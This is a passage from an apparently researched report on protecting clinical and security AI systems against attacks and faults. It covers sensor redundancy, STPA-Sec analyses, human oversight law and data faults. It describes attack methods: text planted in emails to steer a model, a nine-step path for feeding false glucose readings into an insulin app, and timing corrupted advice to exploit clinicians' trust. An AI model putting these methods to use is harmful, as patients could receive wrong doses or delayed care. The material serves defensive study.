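One proposed rule reduces the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails a hospital has no right to cancel a scan, so a model processing that email should not be able to cancel one either. According to The Record, a security news site, the person behind one such proposal acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The rule would limit decision support less, because that software mostly makes recommendations. But it would not stop planted text from lowering a patient's risk score, because the model would still have permission to produce the score.

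Numeric limits have a similar gap. If an insulin pump blocks any single dose above 6 units, an attacker who fools the model can still cause a wrong dose of 6 units, which may be dangerous for some patients. The pump will also block a 7-unit dose when a patient needs one.

### Comparing independent sources

A system can also compare several measurements of the same thing. Suppose three sensors each give a wrong yes-or-no reading 5% of the time, independently of one another, and the system accepts the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong:

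3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the error rate of one sensor. But if all three send their readings through one gateway, a device that passes them on to the network, an attacker who controls the gateway can change all three and make the majority wrong at any time. The false readings also agree, so a check for disagreement doesn't detect them.

The gateway can matter even without an attacker. If a gateway fault corrupts all three readings 1% of the time, the overall error rate rises from 0.7% to 1.7%, and the gateway causes more than half of the errors.

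*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) was written mostly by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries. It explains that a system with two components can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, while a system with three can keep operating. The table applies this to the sensors in the example, where the pair switches to a fallback whenever its readings differ.

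| Arrangement | Ordinary faults only | Attacker controls one sensor | Attacker controls the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% wrong | 100% wrong | 100% wrong |
| Two sensors, fallback if they differ | 0.25% wrong, 9.5% fallback | 5% wrong, 95% fallback | 100% wrong |
| Three sensors, majority | 0.7% wrong | 9.8% wrong | 100% wrong |

The pair accepts fewer wrong readings than the trio, but it uses the fallback for almost one reading in ten. The trio avoids this, though when an attacker controls one of its sensors, its error rate is almost twice that of a single uncompromised sensor.

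The same reasoning applies to models. Delseny and colleagues suggest using models that differ in their training data, type, hardware or sensors, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all. Different sensors help most against an attacker who controls a gateway, provided the sensors also have separate connections. But Delseny and colleagues warn that engineers will find it hard to show that learned models fail independently. They also note that engineers tend to use machine learning where no other method works as well, so a truly different second method is hard to find.

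A fallback does not need to match the model's performance. Delseny and colleagues describe a design in which a monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler one when it detects an error. The simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can be much surer of how it will behave. The design depends on the monitor detecting errors, and Delseny and colleagues say that nobody could yet guarantee this for monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs or unusual activity inside the model.

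### Finding the weak points of a medical device

Engineers need a way to decide where to put these safeguards. A traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis, examines how each component could fail. Elnawawy and colleagues object that this method can identify a vulnerable glucose meter without showing how its false readings would affect the model's predictions.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the method is based on the assumption that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Analysts first define the harm they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions. An insulin dose, for example, might be missing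 when the patient needs it, harmful when given, badly timed, or delivered for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action. A security version, STPA-Sec, includes causes that an attacker creates.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, applied STPA-Sec to d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the app for sale. They chose dangerously low blood sugar as the harm and giving too much insulin as the unsafe action. They assumed that the patient's glucose meter sent its readings to a cloud server over home Wi-Fi, through a router with a known, unpatched security flaw.

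A language model then produced a nine-step attack. The attacker identifies the patient's network and the router's flaw, gets into the network, compromises the connection between meter and server, and interprets the readings. The attacker then replaces the readings with values calculated to mislead the model that predicts the patient's blood sugar. The prediction is wrong, the dose calculator recommends too much insulin, and the patient or a pump delivers it.

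This path has several points where the attack could be stopped without changing the model. The meter could sign its readings, the app could ask for a second measurement before a large dose, and the pump could limit the dose. However, Mitra and colleagues report no test of the attack on a real device, so its success remains a prediction.

In an earlier manual review of 15 medical devices that use machine learning, they judged 11 susceptible to false data. They also inspected the public summaries of FDA-authorised devices and found that for more than 65% of them, the manufacturer described no security assessment or an inadequate one, although recent summaries mention security more often. They found over 1,460 adverse event reports for such devices from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. These reports do not show how often attacks occur, because finding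 the causes would take a much deeper investigation.

Elnawawy and colleagues had already tested part of such a path. They used records from six people with type 1 diabetes and a published model that predicts blood sugar. The published model substituted for a commercial one whose design is secret. Their simulated attacker could change readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which measures about every five minutes, but not the finger-prick readings that patients enter by hand. The attack aimed to make normal or low blood sugar look high. It succeeded in 28% to 100% of cases, depending on the patient, the starting level and whether the patient had eaten.

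This experiment supports the case for protecting the whole system. The attacker's false readings had to be plausible for a patient, but the changes did not have to be too small to notice. A model trained to withstand tiny changes could therefore still respond to those readings as if they were true. A rule that compared the monitor's reading with a recent finger-prick reading might have caught the difference, because the attacker could not alter both. The experiment did not include such a rule, and patients take finger-prick readings too rarely to check every prediction. The model may still matter somewhat. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories had produced a more robust model, but they did not test this.

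Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated much of the analysis and applied it to five FDA-cleared devices. Their tool searched a public database for flaws in the connected equipment and selected 57 of 165 records as describing ways to insert false data. The researchers checked the 57 and confirmed 36. Fourteen of those had no fix yet, including three that were critical. There may well be other flaws, because the tool searched only the ten most recent records for each technology and manufacturers keep many details secret.

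The tool also wrote an attack scenario for each genuine flaw. Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy, but this average gives each of the five devices equal weight. Weighting every scenario equally gives about 89%, because accuracy was 76.5% for the device with the most scenarios, an eye-disease detector called IDx-DR. Two language models judged the scenarios, and nobody carried out the attacks. The results are still useful as a list of places to look. For IDx-DR, one scenario involved an attack through a separate image-viewing program, and the suggested remedies included avoiding that program and authenticating the data attached to each image.

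This kind of analysis also finds dangers that involve neither an attack nor a broken part. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, examined a prototype robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding the robot's state. The design therefore blocks movement and X-rays until the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved. The patient can stop the robot by voice, and a separate emergency stop cuts its motors without relying on the software that interprets speech.

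Safeguards need the same scrutiny as the rest of the system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes repeating the analysis after each addition. Its example is a program that checks a model's outputs and suppresses correct answers. In a hospital, such a program could silence a true sepsis alert.

### Shared weaknesses and forced fallbacks

Supporters of robust models can reply that safeguards often have the same weaknesses as the model. A second model may fail on the same altered scan, and a rule that compares two readings fails if both come through the same compromised router. Even a well-separated safeguard has to catch every attack that gets past the model, and a model that is easier to fool lets more attacks through.

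If a safeguard stops 90% of wrong outputs and attacks always fool the model, 10% of attacks succeed. If the same safeguard is paired with a robust model that attacks fool 26% to 43% of the time, as in Mouton and colleagues' tests, only 2.6% to 4.3% succeed. This is a good reason to use both a robust model and a safeguard where attacks are likely and harmful. But the calculation assumes that the safeguard fails independently of the model, and the gain shrinks if the attacks that fool the robust model are also the ones that the safeguard misses.

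Attackers can also exploit a fallback. In the sensor example, someone who controls one of the two sensors can trigger the fallback 95% of the time without getting a false reading accepted. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans waiting and reads 100 an hour. With the model working, staff read the 83 scans it flags first, which takes 50 minutes. If an attacker forces them to read in order of arrival, an urgent scan waits about five hours on average. The model's accuracy figure is unchanged because the model has given no wrong answer.

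Designers can make forced fallbacks less damaging. A third sensor would stop one compromised sensor from triggering the fallback on its own, though it would lead to more wrong readings, as the table shows. The fallback could keep some of the model's benefit, for example by letting referring doctors mark scans as urgent. Repeated switches to the fallback may also indicate an attack. For language models, David C similarly suggests that security teams investigate failed attempts to use connected tools, because attackers usually need several tries.

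Forced fallbacks are harder to accept when patients depend on the device from minute to minute. Elnawawy and colleagues criticise the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating security flaws, for treating the loss of a glucose management system like the loss of a website, even though it could cause a patient irreversible harm where a website's users may only be annoyed. Switching off the model in such a device at the first sign of trouble is safe only if the patient has another way to measure blood sugar and work out a dose.

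## The view that the professional who decides is the safeguard

Besides signatures, dose limits and fallbacks, a decision support system has a person who can refuse its advice. Many lawmakers and professional bodies treat that person as a main protection against wrong outputs.

Clinicians and analysts often have information that the model lacks. If an attacker raises a patient's glucose readings, the model receives only the false numbers, but a nurse may notice sweating and confusion, which are signs of low blood sugar. An analyst who doubts an alert about a strange login can phone the employee. These checks work like the independent sensors described earlier and don't pass through a gateway that the attacker controls.

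Even when a person examines the same file as the model, an attack designed for the model may not work on the person. A radiologist can still see the signs of pneumonia in a scan if the attacker's changes are too faint to notice. An attacker also can't copy a radiologist or test a thousand altered scans on one. But this advantage disappears if the attacker erases the signs from the scan or changes the only available reading.

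An attack on the model does harm only if somebody acts on the result. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, therefore describe attacks that fool the model as "only halfway successful". They also argue that attacks can limit themselves, because people tend to lose trust in a system after seeing it make obvious errors, and further attacks achieve nothing once people stop following its advice. This limit depends on people seeing the errors, and if an urgent scan is wrongly placed at the bottom of the queue, the error may go unnoticed for hours.

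### Rules that rely on human judgment

In the United States, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device, partly because a professional makes the decision. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets the conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. Exempt software must let professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA expects professionals to combine the recommendation with other information they have. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said the view in Congress was that such software needed no regulation because the decision was "still firmly the physician's".

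The exemption does not cover software that analyses scans or continuous glucose readings, which remains a device. It also excludes software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. A sepsis alert would probably fall into this group. The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them. It recommends that exempt software show professionals any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This would help with a disconnected sensor, but a plausible false value would probably produce no warning.

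Professional rules make the doctor responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in 2024. Under this document, a doctor who follows a model's advice without a reason may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the advice should write down why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient is harmed. Busy doctors may therefore find it easier to agree with the model.

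The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) asks for a licensed physician to review every output before it affects care. It also calls for regular practice and documented procedures so that doctors can still work when the system is unavailable. Practice matters for the review too, because a doctor who can no longer read a scan alone is poorly placed to catch the system's errors.

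These rules are harder to apply when software acts with less supervision. The FSMB (2026) has set up a working group whose tasks include reassessing its policy. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) reports that a Utah state office was going ahead with a pilot of AI-enabled prescription renewals although the state's medical licensing board had called for the pilot to be suspended.

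The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. These duties do not apply yet. They are due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

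Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute. One practical difficulty is that a supplier can warn users about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist must read in an hour.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently accepted 30% of false matches, both would accept only 9%. But they compare the same two faces, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. Under the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance for England and Wales, trained staff review alerts and decide whether to act.

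Security agencies give similar advice for computers that control industrial equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly with American, British and other agencies, recommends involving operators so that they can supply context, help catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. However, it urges caution where a model directly influences the controls, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

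All these rules give a person the authority to reject bad advice, but that authority helps little if the person does not notice that the advice is bad. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warned that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

### How deference changes the error rate

The protection a person provides depends heavily on how often that person defers to the model. Suppose that corrupted advice is always wrong, that an unaided person errs in a share e of cases, and that the person defers in a share d of cases and otherwise decides alone. The error rate is then:

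d + (1 − d) × e

If a person's error rate without software, e, is 20% and the software's advice is always wrong, a person who defers to it in 30% of cases has an error rate of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. For a person who defers in 90% of cases, the rate is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 92%. The person who defers in 30% of cases blocks more than half of the wrong advice, but still errs more than twice as often as someone without the software.

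Deferring less to the model would probably help when it has been corrupted, but professionals would also reject more of its correct advice when it is working. The last column of this table assumes a model that errs in 5% of cases when nobody has corrupted it.

| Share of cases in which the person defers | Errors with corrupted advice | Errors with sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 44% | 15.5% |
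| 90% | 92% | 6.5% |

If attackers corrupt 1% of the advice, the person who defers 90% of the time errs in about 7.4% of all cases and the more sceptical person in about 15.8%. The more sceptical person makes fewer errors overall only if attackers corrupt more than about 16% of the advice. As with adversarial training, the threshold falls if errors caused by attacks do more harm than ordinary ones.

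A professional would do much better by deferring often when the advice is sound and rarely when it is corrupted. Telling the two apart requires some sign of trouble, such as a symptom that contradicts the model's score. General warnings to be careful may make the professional defer less in both cases.

The formula also assumes that people defer equally often on easy and hard cases. If a person defers in 30% of cases, and those include every case they would have got wrong alone, corrupted advice leads to errors in 30% of cases. If they defer only in cases they would have got right, the error rate is 50%.

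### Testing the person and the model together

Fan and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the person and the model as one system. They argue that most of the few earlier studies that included people checked separately whether an altered input fooled the model and whether it fooled a person. Separate tests don't measure how the model's answer affects the person's judgment or how an error affects later trust.

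To show how rare joint testing is, the researchers searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Fifteen keywords, such as "trust" and "behavior", reduced the list to 5,719. Software then compared each abstract with descriptions of six human-related topics, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They judged that only nine papers, about 0.1% of the original list, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four concerned trust, three concerned ethics and social effects, two concerned how people perceive altered inputs, and none concerned the effect on decisions.

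The search probably missed some work, because a paper can include an experiment with people without emphasizing it in the abstract. Fan and colleagues count no papers for 2021, yet they cite a study from that year with human readers of altered medical images. Even if the true number were ten times their count, it would be about 1% of the list.

Their own model of reliance gives each person a trust score that changes from case to case. After each case, the person rates the model's performance. A second term covers the person and the task: self-confidence and high risk lower reliance, while time pressure and complexity raise it. A weighted average of the rating and this second term gives a fresh score r, which updates the running trust score:

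new trust = α × old trust + (1 − α) × r

A high α means that trust changes slowly. If the new trust score reaches a threshold, the person follows the model on the next case. Otherwise the person decides alone.

For example, suppose trust starts at 0.8, α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and trust depends only on the model's past performance. The person rates a visibly wrong answer 0.1 and a good one 0.9. One wrong answer lowers trust to 0.66, so the person decides the next case alone. One good answer then raises trust to about 0.71, and the person follows the model again. Two wrong answers in a row lower trust to about 0.55, and it takes three good ones to bring it back above the threshold.

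Two parts of the model are doubtful. Fan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences, but in their formula reliance falls as risk rises. They also note that reliance may rise with complexity and then decline, but their formula simply squares complexity, which cannot reproduce that pattern. Neither problem affects their mathematical analysis of timing, because they set all the personal and task terms to zero there.

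### When an attack does the most harm

In that analysis, an attacker chooses which of a series of cases to corrupt. If the person trusts the model at that moment, the attack succeeds and the person then stops trusting the model. The middle column below applies the analysis's formulas to the error rates from its simulation, 20% for the model and 10% for the person, and assumes that corrupted advice is always wrong. The right-hand column applies the same formulas to a model that errs in 5% of cases and a person who errs in 20%. In the last row, trust returns after the fifth case.

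| Cases attacked, out of ten | Average error, person more accurate | Average error, model more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| First | 19% | 28% |
| Last | 28% | 14.5% |
| First two | 19% | 28% |
| Last two | 27% | 16% |
| First and last | 32% | 30% |

In the middle column, attacking the last two cases does slightly less harm than attacking only the last one, because the first attack makes the person wary and they reject the second. Attacking the first and last cases does the most harm because good advice in between restores the person's trust.

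An attack on the first case alone leaves the person better off than no attack, since it stops them from following a model less accurate than they are. Fan and colleagues assumed, as a precaution, that the person is more accurate than the model. If the model is more accurate, the advice on when to make a single attack reverses. An early, obvious error then does more harm than a late one because the person abandons a good model for the remaining nine cases. An attacker might therefore want staff to notice the error, just as they might try to force a hospital onto its fallback.

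The formulas also assume that trust lost after an early attack never returns, except in the first-and-last plan. If trust returned after the fifth case in every plan, the two early plans in the middle column would cause errors in 24% of cases instead of 19%. Attacking the first and last cases would still do the most harm.

Fan and colleagues then simulated sequences of ten cases with zero to ten attacks. The most harmful plan used only two. With more attacks, the harm levelled off or declined as the simulated person began to override the model. Two attacks did more harm when spread out than when made back to back. Changing the person's accuracy affected the results more than changing the model's, and simulated people with a low threshold for trust were easier to mislead.

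These results come from a computer simulation in which no clinician or analyst took part and the simulated person followed fixed rules. The attacker knew those rules completely but could not deceive the person directly. In the main runs, the person's rating of the model was low after an override and high otherwise, so it did not depend directly on whether the advice was right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real reliance varies much more between people and tasks, and that many decisions involve a team rather than the one person they modelled.

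Feedback is also faster in the simulation than in many hospitals. The simulated person rates the model after every case, but a radiologist may learn only months later that a scan marked normal showed an early tumour. The radiologist would keep trusting the model in the meantime, so an attacker could corrupt many more than two answers before anyone became suspicious. The finding that a few attacks work best is therefore more plausible for errors that staff discover quickly, such as a false alarm about a healthy patient.

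As one defence, Fan and colleagues suggest making people's reliance on the model harder to predict, for example with checks at random times. A hospital could have radiologists record their own reading of a random tenth of scans before they see the model's answer. If an attacker corrupted 20 answers, there would be an 88% chance that at least one fell in the sample. With only two corrupted answers, the chance would be 19%. A larger sample would catch more, but Fan and colleagues accept that extra checks can slow work and make users needlessly sceptical.

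## The view that ordinary sensor and data faults come first

A glucose sensor that reads too low can lead a patient to skip insulin, even if no one has tampered with it. Supporters of this view want hospitals and manufacturers to deal with missing, wrong and outdated data before they prepare for attacks. They argue mainly that ordinary faults already injure people, while recorded attacks on clinical models are rare. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) draw a similar contrast between reports about marketed devices, which include actual injuries, and experiments with altered medical images, which can identify hazards "without establishing attributable harm in routine care".

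Data can also become misleading while all the equipment works. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change after a model is trained, so the patterns it learned gradually stop holding. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationally at the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time its false alarms increased, and a smaller share of the patients it flagged were true cases.

### How a fault passes through a model

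Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen:

score = −3 + 0.8 × lactate

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A lactate of 5 gives a score of 1 and a risk of 73%. If the result is missing and the software fills in a typical value of 1.5, the score is −1.8 and the risk 14%. The nurse sees a low-risk patient, and the screen looks just as it would if the laboratory had measured 1.5.

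Other faults distort the risk estimate in different ways. In the next example, a patient's lactate rises steadily from 2 at midnight to 5 at 6 a.m. A device measures it every hour, and the system sends an alert once the estimated risk reaches 50%, which happens at a reading of 3.75.

| Fault | Reading at 6 a.m. | Risk at 6 a.m. | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 73% | 4 a.m. |
| Missing, filled in with 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% | None by 6 a.m. |
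| Frozen since 2 a.m. | 3.0 | 35% | None by 6 a.m. |
| Offset, always 1 too low | 4.0 | 55% | 6 a.m. |
| Drifting, a further 0.3 too low each hour | 3.2 | 39% | None by 6 a.m. |
| Mistimed, arriving two hours late | 4.0 | 55% | 6 a.m. |
| Noisy, up to 1 too high or too low | 4.0 to 6.0 | 55% to 86% | Between 2 and 6 a.m. |

A frozen reading is correct when it freezes and stays nearly correct while the patient is stable. The error grows only if the patient's condition changes, so the fault does most harm to the patients the alert is meant to find. Drift is also hard to catch, because each hourly error is too small to trigger a rule that rejects sudden jumps.

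The offset and the delay produce the same reading at 6 a.m., but the offset requires recalibration and the delay requires a repair to the clock or network. The same offset can also be harmless. In a patient whose lactate is 1.5, a reading 1 too low reduces the predicted risk from 14% to 7%, which changes no decision.

How best to handle a gap depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. A value is missing completely at random if, for example, a porter drops a blood tube. It is missing at random if the gap depends only on recorded facts, as when staff test older patients more often and the record includes age. It is missing not at random if the gap depends on the unseen value itself, as when the sickest patients are too unstable for staff to draw blood. Filling the gap with a typical value is most misleading for those patients.

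Engineers have several alternatives, each with its own weakness. Reusing the last measurement has the same effect as a frozen sensor. Adding a marker for "not measured" lets the model learn that untested patients tend to be healthier, because doctors saw no reason to test them. If the laboratory's analyser then breaks down, every patient gets the marker and the model lowers its risk estimate for all of them. A more cautious method is to calculate the risk across the missing measurement's plausible range. In the example, lactate values between 1 and 5 give risks from 10% to 73%, a range wide enough that the nurse should get the test done.

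Security models face the same problem when a computer stops sending records. If the monitoring program on a laptop crashes and the software records zero suspicious events for each hour without data, the laptop drops to the bottom of the analyst's queue, alongside computers on which nothing happened. A regular signal confirming that each monitoring program is running would distinguish a crashed program from a computer with no suspicious events. Clock errors can also hide events from a model. If one server's clock runs ten minutes fast, a login that preceded a file transfer may appear to follow it, and a model that looks for that sequence will miss it. Security software can also cause outages, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

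### Sensors that misled patients

In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which patients wear to monitor glucose continuously, gave falsely low readings. Someone who trusts such a reading may eat more carbohydrate or delay insulin when their blood sugar is already high. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths that Abbott had reported as associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. The agency gave the recall its most serious classification. The fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. The sensors may not have caused every injury, but no attack on a medical model described so far has been linked to nearly as many injuries or deaths.

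The sensors contain the fault whether or not a learned model uses their readings. Mitra and colleagues list twiist, an automated insulin system that works with the Libre 3 Plus. Twiist's algorithm does not use machine learning, but any controller would calculate a dose from the same false reading. The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when a sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. However, the sensors are meant to replace meter tests for most treatment decisions, so a patient without symptoms may have nothing to compare the reading with.

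The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall* describes an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, with two reported injuries and no deaths. Elnawawy and colleagues' simulated attacker, described above, deliberately produced the same kind of error.

A small average error in pulse oximeters can have large effects. These devices shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had given COVID-19 patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients in intensive care, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. Readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker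 skin than for those with lighter skin.

The effect on decisions was much larger. The NHS advised people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, depending on the oximeter, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings were above 94% for people with lighter skin, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for people with darker skin. False alarms were less common for people with darker skin.

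A threshold explains much of the difference. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings vary around 92.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 16% of readings exceed a threshold of 94%. If every reading is one point higher, the share rises to 37%.

Subtracting a fixed amount for darker skin would not solve the problem, because the error changes with the patient's oxygen level. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in experiments on pigs that pigment weakens the oximeter's response to changes in oxygen. Patient studies have found that the overestimate grows as oxygen falls, so the error is largest when the patient is in most danger. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), responds partly to this concern with recommendations for testing. A model that uses oximeter readings can inherit the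 error, and an overall accuracy figure can hide it.

### Models that recognise the scanner

Sensor faults can also mislead a model during training. If most of the sick patients in the training data had their scans on one machine, the model can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Bender, Knopp and colleagues tested this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026), using photoacoustic imaging, a newer method that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves they produce. They examined four units of the same commercial scanner. One had several broken sensor elements, and in another every eighth element recorded its signal slightly too early.

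The researchers corrected these visible faults in images from the two scanners, then trained a network to tell which scanner had produced each image. The corrected images still contained enough traces of the scanner for the network to separate them perfectly. Even with patches 3 millimetres square, it scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, provided that the patches included every wavelength of light.

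They then trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. In one version of the training data, the correlation between scanner and disease had a magnitude of 0.5. In an evenly balanced dataset, that would mean 75% of the patients on one scanner were sick, compared with 25% on the other. A model that used only the scanner to make predictions would then be right 75% of the time on similar data, but only 25% at a hospital where the pattern was reversed.

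The trained model behaved much like this, performing well when the link between scanner and disease was at least as strong in the test data as in training, and steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. A model trained on data without the link performed about equally well on every test set. When scanner and disease matched completely in training, a model's answers depended only on the scanner.

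Bender and colleagues used patient images from only two scanners, and small datasets make such shortcuts more likely. But they cite similar problems in MRI and chest X-rays, which are much more established methods. The result also suggests that some of the faint patterns Mouton and colleagues found to predict disease in data from the same source could come from the equipment. Adding noise to test images from the same scanners would not reveal this fault. Testers need images in which the link between scanner and disease is absent or reversed.

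### What reports about medical devices show

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports sent to the FDA from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Actual harm occurred in 16% of the reported events. Mitra and colleagues cite the same analysis as finding that over 80% of the events involved problems in acquiring data.

This last figure gives the view less support than it seems to. In 203 of the 218 events in that group, the device failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical trouble such as a scanner arm moving unexpectedly or a machine overheating. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 events involved data captured with errors, the kind of fault that could enter a model unnoticed. Mistakes in using the devices were also rare, at 7% of events, but 56% of them led to harm, compared with 13% of device problems.

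Later analyses have the same difficulty. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Most involved a glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may report more diligently. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

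The reports also usually do not establish what went wrong inside a device. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classifies 108 of 429 reports as possibly involving the learned model, and another 148 as containing too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues add that the FDA's form has no suitable category for a model that works poorly on a new population or gets worse as patients change. The count therefore probably misses some of the faults that this view emphasises.

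Recalls give somewhat better evidence because a manufacturer has to decide that something needs correcting. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices by August 2024. They had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of those sold as software alone. This fits with physical parts causing many problems, though motors and batteries can fail without corrupting any data. The most frequently reported problems among the recalled devices concerned use (12 devices), software operation (11) and output (10).

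Other counts attribute more recalls to software and measurement problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that software problems led to 85 of 113 recalls, with examples such as wrong drug doses and scans that went missing or went to several patients. In a 2025 study of 182 recall events, covered by MedTech Dive, diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. These analyses support dealing with ordinary faults early, provided that "ordinary" includes software bugs and misuse as well as bad sensor readings.

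Adverse event reports cannot show how often attacks occur. They also cannot give a rate of harm for ordinary faults because, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out, they do not include the number of times people used each device.

### What robustness research covers

If ordinary faults deserve priority, we might expect researchers to study them more than attacks. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) identified eight kinds of robustness tested in 274 publications.

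| Kind of robustness | Example |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Blur, noise or a rotated image |
| Missing data | A measurement unavailable when the model runs |
| Label noise | Treatment records used in place of diagnoses |
| Imbalanced data | Only 11% of the patients in a dataset died |
| Feature extraction and selection | Image measurements that vary with the contrast setting |
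| Model specification and learning | Results that depend on training settings |
| External data and domain shift | A different scanner, age group or type of admission |
| Adversarial attacks | A scan altered to change the diagnosis |

Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations, because one publication could cover several models or kinds of data. Unintentional changes to inputs were the most common subject, at 27%, and imbalanced data the least common, at 3%. Attacks appeared only in work on deep learning, where they made up 15% of the deep-learning combinations, or about 40 of the 526. Medical researchers have therefore not neglected ordinary faults in favour of attacks.

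Nearly all the work on attacks used images, and only one study altered clinical notes, although sepsis alerts now use them. Missing data came up in 20% of the combinations based on clinical data, even though patient records normally have gaps. Frozen and mistimed signals have no category of their own. All eight categories concern the data or the model, so they leave out whether a nurse notices the fault and how long the hospital takes to recover.

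### Why random faults miss the worst case

People who worry more about attacks reply that ordinary faults make a poor test, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a model adds up 100 measurements, and an error in any one of them moves the score by 0.01. If the errors are in random directions, the score typically moves by about 0.1, which is 0.01 times the square root of 100. An attacker who pushes every measurement in the harmful direction moves it by 1.

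For a patient with a score of 0.5, the true risk is 62%. Random errors typically leave the estimated risk between 60% and 65%, whereas the attack lowers it to 38%. The chance that 100 random errors would all shift the estimate in the harmful direction is 1 in 2^100, so testers could add random noise for years without finding this case.

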